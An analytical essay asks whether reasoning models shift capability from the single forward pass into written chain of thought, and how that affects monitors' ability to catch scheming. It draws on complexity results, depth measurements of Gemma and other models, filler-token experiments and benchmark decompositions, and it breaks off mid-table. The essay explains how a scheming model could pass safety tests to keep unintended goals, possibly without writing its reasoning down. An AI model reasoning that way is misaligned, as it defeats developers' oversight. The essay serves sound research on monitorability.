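# Does test-time compute scaling shift AI capability away from the single forward pass?

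## What is a forward pass, and what changed with reasoning models?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For several years developers made these models more capable mainly by enlarging the networks and training them on more text. Since late 2024 they have also trained models to reason at length in writing before answering, and scores on difficult mathematics and programming problems have risen steeply. Some of the new ability lies in the written reasoning, which a person or a second program can read, and some may lie in the network's internal arithmetic, which researchers can only partly interpret. The balance between the two affects how easily a capable model could hide a plan from its developers.

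### How a model produces a token

A forward pass is one run of a language model's network, from the input through all the layers to a prediction of the next token. The network turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers. Small models have a few dozen layers, and some large ones have a hundred or more. At each position in the text, a layer draws in information from earlier positions, then transforms the result. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software around the network picks one.

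To get the next token, the software appends the one just chosen to the question and runs the network again, now on 51 tokens. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 forward passes.

Within the stack, information moves only upwards. A new pass can reuse intermediate results from earlier tokens, but layer 10 can use only what the layers below it produced, not the output of layer 30. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, only a written token can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. The paper defines "opaque serial depth" as the longest sequence of dependent computation steps a model can take without passing through readable text. For an ordinary Transformer, that is the depth of a single forward pass.

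*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a school problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model answered at once, it wrote 27, which is wrong. After seeing an example with worked steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9. The 3 was already in the input when the model produced the 9, so only one addition remained.

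A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before or between its answers and actions. Writing more of it is the main way to use extra test-time compute, the computation used to run a model after training. A model's no-CoT capability is how well it does when it must answer without writing any reasoning.

### What pretraining and reinforcement learning reward

In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of existing text, mostly human writing. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pretraining rewards matching the text, so it rewards a correct answer only where the text contains it. The model at the end of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, is called the base model.

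In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, something scores the whole response, and the procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), an unusually full account from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how it trained a model named R1-Zero directly from a base model. For each problem, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses. A program compared each final answer with the known one or, for coding problems, ran the code against tests. The model also earned an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers, but nothing scored the content of that reasoning.

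The 16 responses then compete with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses to a problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. (The format reward cancels out if every response has the correct format.) Each right response then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the four right responses more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. A response that reached the right answer by luck is reinforced as much as one that proved it. If all 16 responses are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

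R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its responses grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

The reasoning also became hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed in a single response. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly worse performance. This tradeoff illustrates a worry of Brown-Cohen and colleagues: training a model to imitate human writing gives a reason to expect that the words in its chain of thought mean what a human reader would take them to mean, but rewarding it for solving hard problems does not. They think reasoning training has so far shaped the chain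 of thought less than pretraining has, but that this may change if developers scale up reasoning training a lot.

### From a way of prompting to a standard setting

Chain of thought started as a prompting technique. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples in front of each question. The largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. There was little or no gain on problems that needed only one step, or for models much smaller than 100 billion parameters (weights). When the reasoning came after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* dates the best-known version, adding "think step by step", to a May 2022 paper.

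OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time per question. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The two models differ in training as well as in how much they write, so the 62-point gap does not measure the effect of the writing alone.

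Prompted and trained reasoning differ in length and in how training treats the reasoning text. OpenAI explained in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that when a chat model reasons on request, its reasoning must be as helpful and harmless as its other output. A reasoning model's training does not penalize the chain of thought, and selects for whatever text helps the model reach a high-scoring answer.

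DeepSeek released R1 and its method in January 2025, and other developers could build on both. By 2026, customers could set how much a model reasoned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five effort levels, from "low" to "max", and Docker's documentation lists four for Google's Gemini 3, from "minimal" to "high". Claude's effort level is softer guidance. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model determines on each request whether to reason and how much, and no level guarantees that it will reason.

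Users can no longer turn off reasoning in some models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide says that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept the setting "none", while the cheaper GPT-6 Luna does. Outside testers therefore need another way to measure what Astra can do without a chain of thought.

Better results also don't always come with longer text. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). According to the company's own figures in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test of long professional assignments, with 22% fewer output tokens. A model may need fewer tokens because it writes fewer unnecessary ones or because it does more in each forward pass, and we can't tell which from the token count.

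### Scheming, and the argument under test

Scheming means behaving well in training or testing to protect or advance goals the developers did not intend. To scheme during a safety test, a model with such a goal would have to recognise the test and infer what the testers hope to see. It would also have to work out that it should pass, because failing would lead to retraining that would remove the goal. Its behaviour would then look exactly like that of a well-behaved model.

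If the model writes those steps down, someone can catch them. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see, which may include the chain of thought. If the same steps take place inside forward passes, the observer sees a good answer without any warning of the steps that produced it.

That is the background to a moderately hopeful argument about reasoning models:

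1. Scheming takes several steps of reasoning, each of which depends on the one before.
2. One forward pass holds too few such steps.
3. Recent growth in capability comes from written steps, much more than from passes that can do more on their own.
4. So scheming capable of harm would show in text, and would go on showing there for longer than if the same capability had come from stronger forward passes.

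The claim that scheming takes several steps fits deliberate scheming, as in the example above. It fits less well if training can instil a habit of behaving well whenever a prompt resembles a test, because a habit needs no fresh deliberation.

Complexity theory partly supports the claim about a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems if certain widely held conjectures are true. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning before it writes anything. This does not establish how many steps a harmful scheme needs.

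The depth of the networks is indirect evidence of where recent growth comes from. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by this account the number of steps available inside a forward pass has grown far more slowly since then than scores have. But a network can get more out of the same number of steps, for example by recalling a result that an earlier model had to derive. OpenAI also expects larger pretrained models to be able to do more reasoning inside the network, because they use more computation on each token.

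Developers could also deliberately increase how much a model works out without writing it down. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another model or of the same model given more time, might teach a network to reach conclusions without the pages of written reasoning they once required. Recurrent depth, a design that runs some layers several times before writing a token, would lengthen the unwritten computation.

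The conclusion also depends on the text staying readable and reflecting the reasoning that produces the behaviour. If nobody can interpret what a model writes, the text won't reveal scheming, even if the model has to write in order to scheme.

### What "shift" can mean

The claim that capability has shifted from the forward pass to written reasoning could refer to at least three things: the share of capability that written reasoning supplies, the model's absolute performance without it, or the gap between performance with and without it. These can move in different directions. The invented scores below show the number of problems solved out of 100.

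| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning | Gap | Share from writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Newer | 35 | 80 | 45 | 56% |
| Later still | 50 | 98 | 48 | 49% |

Between the older and the newer model, the share that comes from writing rises from a third to more than half. Forward-pass ability also rises, from 20 to 35, and the newer model solves more problems without any text than the older one solved with it. So a growing share is not evidence that forward-pass ability has stopped growing. In the last row, the share falls even though the gap between results with and without text is at its widest.

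(The share is also a rough measure. It treats all problems as equal, when the ones that only written reasoning can solve are probably the harder ones, and a different test would give different percentages.)

The safety argument depends on a model's absolute scores with and without written reasoning, not on the share of its ability that writing supplies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model can do serious harm once it scores 80 with written reasoning, and can scheme without writing once it scores 50 without it. The newer model in the table would then be dangerous but would have to plan in text, which a monitor can read. The later model would not have to plan in text. How much time developers have between those two thresholds depends on how fast forward-pass ability and total capability each rise.

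## What can one forward pass compute, and what do written steps add?

A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence. Widening the layers lets it do more operations at once, but units in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's results. If step 60 of a calculation needs the result of step 59, the two steps have to happen in different layers.

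Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists a series of shuffles. The obvious method is to update the ball's position after each shuffle. A 100-layer network that used this method at one shuffle per layer could track at most 100 shuffles in one forward pass, even if it were a thousand times wider.

An immediate answer from this network takes about 100 layer-steps in sequence. A longer prompt barely changes that, because the network processes the prompt's positions in parallel. But if the model writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, each token can carry a result from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next. The sequence can then be up to 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 layer-steps long, though many tokens carry no intermediate result. Each token also carries little information. Google's Gemma 3 models, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, have a vocabulary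 of 262,144 tokens, so one token carries at most 18 bits.

### What fixed depth rules out

Complexity theorists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. With one processor per gate, the depth is also the time the computation takes.

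TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth is the same for every input length n and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with n. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some may be MAJORITY gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add. They started from their earlier result in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022): a Transformer of fixed depth that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. They see this limit as a consequence of designing for training at massive scale, which needs computations that run in parallel, and they expect any architecture that scales as well to have similar limits. According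 to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on Transformers without a chain of thought tend to place them inside TC⁰.

Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some Transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side covers everything a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can do in about t(n) steps. The right side covers everything it can do with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. (They also proved an upper limit on time, of roughly t(n)² + n² steps.) What the model gains therefore depends on how the amount of writing grows with the input:

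| Tokens written before answering | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most L, the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. Tracking the ball takes five states. To simulate such a machine, the model writes the current state as a token, and the next pass reads that token and the next input symbol, then writes the new state. For a Turing machine, each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. A later pass adds up the past moves to find where the head is, then looks up what the machine last wrote there.

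A logarithmic number of tokens is only about 20 for an input of a million symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem where so few tokens would help.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion with circuits in place of Turing machines. Their main theorem is

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

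In words, if a circuit of about T gates can solve a problem, so can a Transformer of constant depth that writes about T tokens. The other two entries are the width, which only needs to grow as log n, and the precision, which stays constant. Each token records the output of one gate. The model then reads that token as input, so later gates can use the result without requiring more layers. This lets the model evaluate a circuit of any depth one gate at a time.

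They also tightened the limit for models that write no intermediate steps. If the network stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition, as real hardware does, it can only solve problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the MAJORITY gates. Such a network cannot tell whether a long enough string contains an odd or an even number of ones.

Li and colleagues' central example is a version of the cups problem, in which the task is to find the combined effect of a long list of permutations of five objects. In 1986 Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows as log n. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no constant-depth Transformer can solve it at every length without writing intermediate steps, but one that writes roughly n tokens can.

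They then trained small Transformers from scratch on the task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Networks that wrote out each partial result solved the task. A chain of thought also gives a network extra training labels, one for each partial result. To check whether these labels explained the gain, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same partial results at each position without feeding them back in as input, and those networks still failed.

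### What the theorems assume

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, though most complexity theorists believe they do. Other examples depend on other unproven separations. For instance, the claim that a Transformer without written steps cannot decide whether a directed path links two points in a network depends on the assumption that TC⁰ does not contain the larger class NL.

The positive results also use a slightly idealised Transformer. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, attention gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the others, and the normalisation step is a little more general than usual. They proved only that suitable weights exist and, as they point out, training may not find them. The upper limits hold however the model is trained, because they apply to every possible choice of weights.

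A more practical problem is that all of this concerns inputs that grow without limit while the depth stays fixed. In the cups example, instead of following the ball, a network could combine shuffles 1 and 2 into a single shuffle, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at the same time. A list of 1,000 shuffles becomes 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. If each round takes a layer or two, a 100-layer network has enough depth even for a million shuffles, which need 20 rounds. The theorem is still correct, because the number of rounds keeps growing with the list. But the limit for a particular model depends on its depth, and the theorem doesn't rule out a real model solving a list of any realistic length in one pass.

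### Measuring the depth of real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed opaque serial depth in March 2026 as a way to put a number on this. They first define the depth of a network with weights θ and S parameters as

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \in C} \; \text{Length}(P)$$

where C ranges over the circuits that compute the same function as the network and have a size polynomial in S, and P over the paths through each circuit. Without the size limit, an enormous lookup table would count as a shallow way to compute almost anything. Next they mark certain points in the computation as readable, normally the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the largest depth between one readable point and the next. A longer chain of thought therefore adds almost nothing to it, as long as its tokens count as readable.

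Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so they calculate an upper bound on its depth from the operations the network already performs. The algorithm starts at a readable point, follows every route backwards until it meets another readable point, and keeps the longest route. A multiplication counts as one level. Gates take two inputs, so a long sum has to be done in pairs over several rounds, and adding 1,152 numbers (the width of the smallest Gemma 3 model they analysed) takes 11 levels.

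| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

These values are for the longest text each model accepts. The hand calculations give between 170 and 190 levels per layer, so the bound depends mostly on the number of layers. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length has little effect, since doubling it for the 1B model adds 8 levels to more than 4,000. The automatic calculator gives values about 28% higher because it misses some simplifications, but it takes seconds, while calculating by hand takes hours.

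Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The calculator gave a depth of 4,096, much lower than for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They conclude that such designs probably reduce depth. However, the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma has 48, and this difference alone would account for about two thirds of the gap. They also evaluated the mixture-of-experts model on a much shorter text.

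Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since proposed a stricter version called NLS depth. They let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. Under these rules, their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490 for the same network. The bound is lower because a single gate can do several operations in a row, two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit word, and some normalisation runs alongside other work. A depth figure is therefore useful only when compared with others calculated in the same way.

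The larger change is in what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that partly to judgement. Under the newer definition, a point in the computation counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there in pretraining, and if its developers have neither added outputs without a human-understandable meaning nor retrained the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not disqualify a chain of thought, even if it leaves the text garbled. Sheffield and colleagues made this choice so that a developer can work out the depth before training starts. The drawback is that a model whose reasoning nobody can follow may still have a low NLS depth.

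For a standard Transformer with L layers, Sheffield and colleagues put the NLS depth at roughly

$$L\,(17 + 4w + s)$$

where w is the base-2 logarithm of the network's width and s is that of the text length, both rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens comes to 100 × (17 + 56 + 20) = 9,300. Doubling the width raises this to 9,700, while doubling the layers takes it to 18,600. (Running the same layers twice before each token would have the same effect as doubling them.)

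Among open-source models that write a chain of thought, they found none with a depth above 17,000, and they say they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

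A high figure can mean very little, as one of their outliers shows. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 levels of depth come from a normalisation procedure that each of the 61 layers runs twice. The procedure handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the inclusion of these levels a flaw in their definition.

### What needs little depth

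Recall takes few levels of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 18 levels to look up one entry among Gemma 3's 262,144 token vectors, and a table twice as large would need 19. A model that has memorised the answer to a hard problem can return it at once, however long it took someone to derive. Recognising that a prompt resembles a familiar type also takes few levels, if the network can check many features of the prompt in parallel.

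A wide circuit can also replace some sequential work with search. Li and colleagues use this to explain why a logarithmic number of written tokens adds so little. Suppose a chain of thought has ten tokens, each either 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a wide circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it. With 100 such tokens, there are about 10³⁰ chains, which is far too many to check this way.

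Networks can also learn shortcuts during training. One of Li and colleagues' four tasks was to add a long list of numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a network can add them all at once, although a person would keep a running total, which looks as serial as following the ball. Shallow networks learned to do the task fairly well on lists of moderate length without writing anything.

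Sheffield and colleagues note that training a model to do several formerly written steps inside one pass would not change its opaque serial depth, because its layers would stay the same.

### Dots in place of reasoning

Written reasoning might help for two reasons. Each token can carry an intermediate result into the next pass, and it also gives the network another position at which to compute. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) separated the two by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots. The dots carry no intermediate results, so any benefit must come from the extra positions.

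In their main task, 3SUM, the network receives a list of digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero when only the last digit of each column's sum is kept. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three qualify because their columns sum to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A list of 12 strings has 220 possible triples.

A four-layer network with 34 million parameters learned to solve the task perfectly when a row of dots separated the question from the answer. Without the dots, it failed on the longer lists, even with five times as many training steps. Pfau and colleagues describe how the dots could help. In one layer, each dot position adds a different pair of strings, and in the next layer it looks for a third string that completes the sum. All the pairs are processed in parallel, so the dots add computation without adding sequential steps. A Transformer with a polynomial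 number of dots is still inside TC⁰, while the same number of meaningful tokens can take it well beyond that class.

Whether the network learned to use the dots depended heavily on its training data. It learned when it also saw written solutions that listed the pairs in a fixed order, with each entry independent of the others. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, were not enough. Pfau and colleagues noted that commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, and they thought models at the time were unlikely to benefit.

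Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 short systems of equations. In a simple case, x = 51, y = 2x − 21, and the model has to find 3y − 79. The steps run 51, 102, 81, 243, 164, and each depends on the one before. DeepSeek V3 got 31% of such problems right when it answered immediately and 61% with filler before the answer. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model tested with its written reasoning suppressed, improved from 31% to 46% with filler.

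Brauer and colleagues examined the network's internal values and found that its computation with filler dots was closer to an ordinary forward pass than to serial reasoning spread across the dots. The intermediate results appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as they did without filler, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result instead appeared internally just before the model wrote it. A chain of four operations already fits within the model's layers, and filler seems to make the model more likely to complete them correctly.

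The values at the filler positions also affected the answer. When Brauer and colleagues replaced them with values from a different problem, that problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's candidate tokens. So a model can do short, dependent reasoning that doesn't appear in its text. On these simple tasks, the researchers could still recover the intermediate values from the network's internal states with 82–94% accuracy.

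### Does strategic planning need depth?

Shallow circuits are thought unable to solve some planning problems, including Markov decision processes, in which a planner chooses actions that lead to new states with known probabilities and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, which implies, if the usual conjectures hold, that circuits whose depth grows only as log n cannot solve such problems in general. This barrier is much stronger than the one for shuffling cups, because combining steps in pairs does not get around it.

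But the result is about finding the best plan in every case, including the hardest, as the problems grow. A schemer needs only a good enough plan for one situation, and it may have read about similar situations during pretraining.

Sheffield and colleagues make a more informal argument about "serially loaded" tasks, which take a lot of thinking in sequence. They expect the schemes that worry them most to be like this, such as starting an unauthorised deployment of a model inside an AI company. A model could consider many strategies in parallel, but they think it might eventually have to pick one, develop it and revise it. They accept that models can do some harmful things without much unwritten reasoning.

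This is plausible for a long campaign, where each revision depends on how the last one turned out. It is much less convincing for a single safety test, which may take only three or four dependent inferences to pass. DeepSeek V3 performs about as many when it solves a system of equations without writing out any steps. Each inference in the safety test is surely harder than a multiplication and may use more layers, but no theorem establishes how many.

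*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that researchers have derived the minimum number of tokens a Transformer must write to solve some well-defined algorithmic problems. Those proofs need a precise input, a measure of its size and a correct answer. Nobody has defined scheming in that way, so the theory can support the claim that sufficiently long and interdependent plans have to pass through text, but we can't use it to determine whether any particular scheme is long enough.

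## How much of the progress since 2024 comes from longer reasoning?

In theory, written steps let a model solve problems that one forward pass cannot. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o can't show how much recent progress came from those steps, because o1's longer reasoning came with reinforcement learning that may also have contributed. The cleanest test is to vary how much a model writes, both before and after reinforcement learning. AI companies could do this easily, but outsiders rarely have access to both versions.

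### Early results with ordinary models

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared spending computation on a larger model with running a smaller one for longer, using models that had not been trained to reason at length. The smaller model revised its own answers or wrote many solutions for a second model to score. On competition mathematics problems that it already solved some of the time, it could beat a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, the extra computation helped little and the larger model did better.

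In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets, with and without prompting for a chain of thought. Written reasoning helped a lot in mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. This fits the theory fairly well, since recalling a fact takes few dependent steps.

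### One model at several lengths

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model, and users could turn its "extended thinking" off or limit how many tokens it used. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested the model in several of these settings. The results have led to two quite different estimates of how much longer reasoning contributes.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed was the model before reasoning training. They credited the improvement with thinking off to training and the further improvement with thinking on to test-time compute, and found the two roughly equal. But even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the improvement they credited to training may have come from longer answers.

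Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, tried to correct for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. He then read off the score the line gave at the older model's answer length. If $s_B$ and $s_R$ are the scores of the base and reasoning models, and $n_B$ and $n_R$ are the lengths at which they write, the total gain splits into two parts:

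$$s_R(n_R) - s_B(n_B) = \underbrace{[s_R(n_B) - s_B(n_B)]}_{\text{training, at equal length}} + \underbrace{[s_R(n_R) - s_R(n_B)]}_{\text{longer reasoning}}$$

On all three tests, the second part was larger:

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
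| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science, multiple choice) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA.

This calculation has some weak points. The shortest answers from 3.7 Sonnet were about twice as long as those from 3.5 Sonnet, so the score at equal length is an extrapolation. A straight-line trend also can't hold for scores close to 0% or 100%. Ord tried S-shaped curves for Mock AIME, and longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain.

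The assumption that 3.7 Sonnet started from 3.5 Sonnet is also a guess. Ord is right that if it started from a better model, reinforcement learning would have contributed even less at equal length. But a better starting model might also have made long reasoning more productive, in which case some of the gain from longer reasoning would be due to pretraining.

The estimate covers one early reasoning model on three math and science tests. Ord says the more important comparison would be between successive generations of reasoning models. Outsiders can't make that comparison cleanly, because each public release also includes improvements unrelated to reinforcement learning.

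### Why the gain has no unique division

Even with perfect data, the percentages would depend on the order in which we count. Take these invented scores:

| Model | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 35% |
| Trained model | 30% | 80% |

The full gain, from the base model with short reasoning to the trained model with long reasoning, is 60 points. Longer reasoning alone raises the base model from 20% to 35%, a gain of 15 points. Training alone adds 10 points. The other 35 points appear only when the model has both training and longer reasoning.

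Ord's method compares the models at the short length first, so training would account for 10 points and length for the remaining 50 (83% of the total). It is equally correct to lengthen the base model's reasoning first, in which case length would account for 15 points and training for 45 (75% of the total).

Ord has data for only three of the four cells, with no score for 3.5 Sonnet writing 30 times as much. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that the older model would have made most of the same gain just by writing more, though a reader could easily conclude that from "82% from inference-scaling". Ord does say that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use longer reasoning productively, which is the joint effect in the table.

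I think Ord's order is still more useful for the question of hidden reasoning, which depends on how much a trained model loses when it can't write at length. In the invented table, the model drops from 80% to 30%, regardless of how we assign the 35 joint points. A developer deciding whether to pay for more reinforcement learning would want the other order.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) comes close to measuring what extra computation does without reasoning training. It gave GPT-4o five attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, GPT-4o's score rose from 13% to 35%. With a single attempt, o1 averaged 89%. On this task, extra computation without the training closed only a small part of the gap to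 o1, although five separate attempts are a poor substitute for one long one.

On GPQA, the same procedure took GPT-4o from 48% to 74%, close to o1's average of 77%. This gain is less impressive than it looks because GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer about 76% of the time.

### Thinking off is not reasoning off

A model with its thinking mode turned off can still work through a problem in its visible answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) examined this in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a separate reasoning stage. The researchers used another language model to judge the answers written with thinking off, and it labeled 92–100% of them as containing implicit reasoning, across three model sizes and three tests.

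According to *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), the answers from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the 2024 AIME were also 2.7 times as long as those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of similar size without a thinking mode. Qwen3's answers included words typical of a model reconsidering its work, and the chat model's included none.

An on/off comparison therefore measures how much long reasoning adds over short reasoning. It will usually understate what written reasoning contributes in total, because the "off" score already includes some. Ord's first column also includes some, so neither comparison measures no-CoT capability. The 4 to 9 points that training added at equal length could come from stronger forward passes or from better use of the same few hundred tokens.

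### What reasoning training is worth in pretraining

Ho and Berg also asked how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement. They took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve $f$ from pretraining compute to benchmark score. They then found the point on the curve that matched the reasoning model's score and divided the compute at that point by the compute $C_{\text{base}}$ that went into the ordinary model:

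$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s_{\text{reasoning}})}{C_{\text{base}}}$$

By this measure, OpenAI would have needed roughly nine times GPT-4o's training compute to get o1's GPQA Diamond score from pretraining alone. For Claude, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. Ho and Berg think reasoning is plausibly a bigger improvement than the Transformer was, at least on these tests.

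They call the estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to fit the curves to and had to guess which model each reasoning model came from. They also ignored improvements in pretraining methods, so the true gain could be larger. The figure includes the benefit of thinking for longer when the model is in use, so a higher token limit tends to raise the "training" gain.

The estimate is still useful for the argument about scheming, which compares today's models with larger pretrained models of the same capability. A tenfold increase in pretraining is a lot to have avoided. But we can't convert the estimate directly into a difference in forward-pass ability, because ordinary models such as GPT-4o also write out some reasoning on these tests.

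### Outside mathematics

The pattern that Sprague and colleagues found has weakened since developers began training models to reason. Balachandran and colleagues compared four conventional models with five reasoning models on eight tasks, including planning, navigation and spatial reasoning. These are the average scores for GPT-4o and o1, the pair that Ho and Berg also used:

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 | Difference (points) |
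|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT logic puzzles | 13.0% | 88.9% | 75.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3% | 73.3% | 66.0 |
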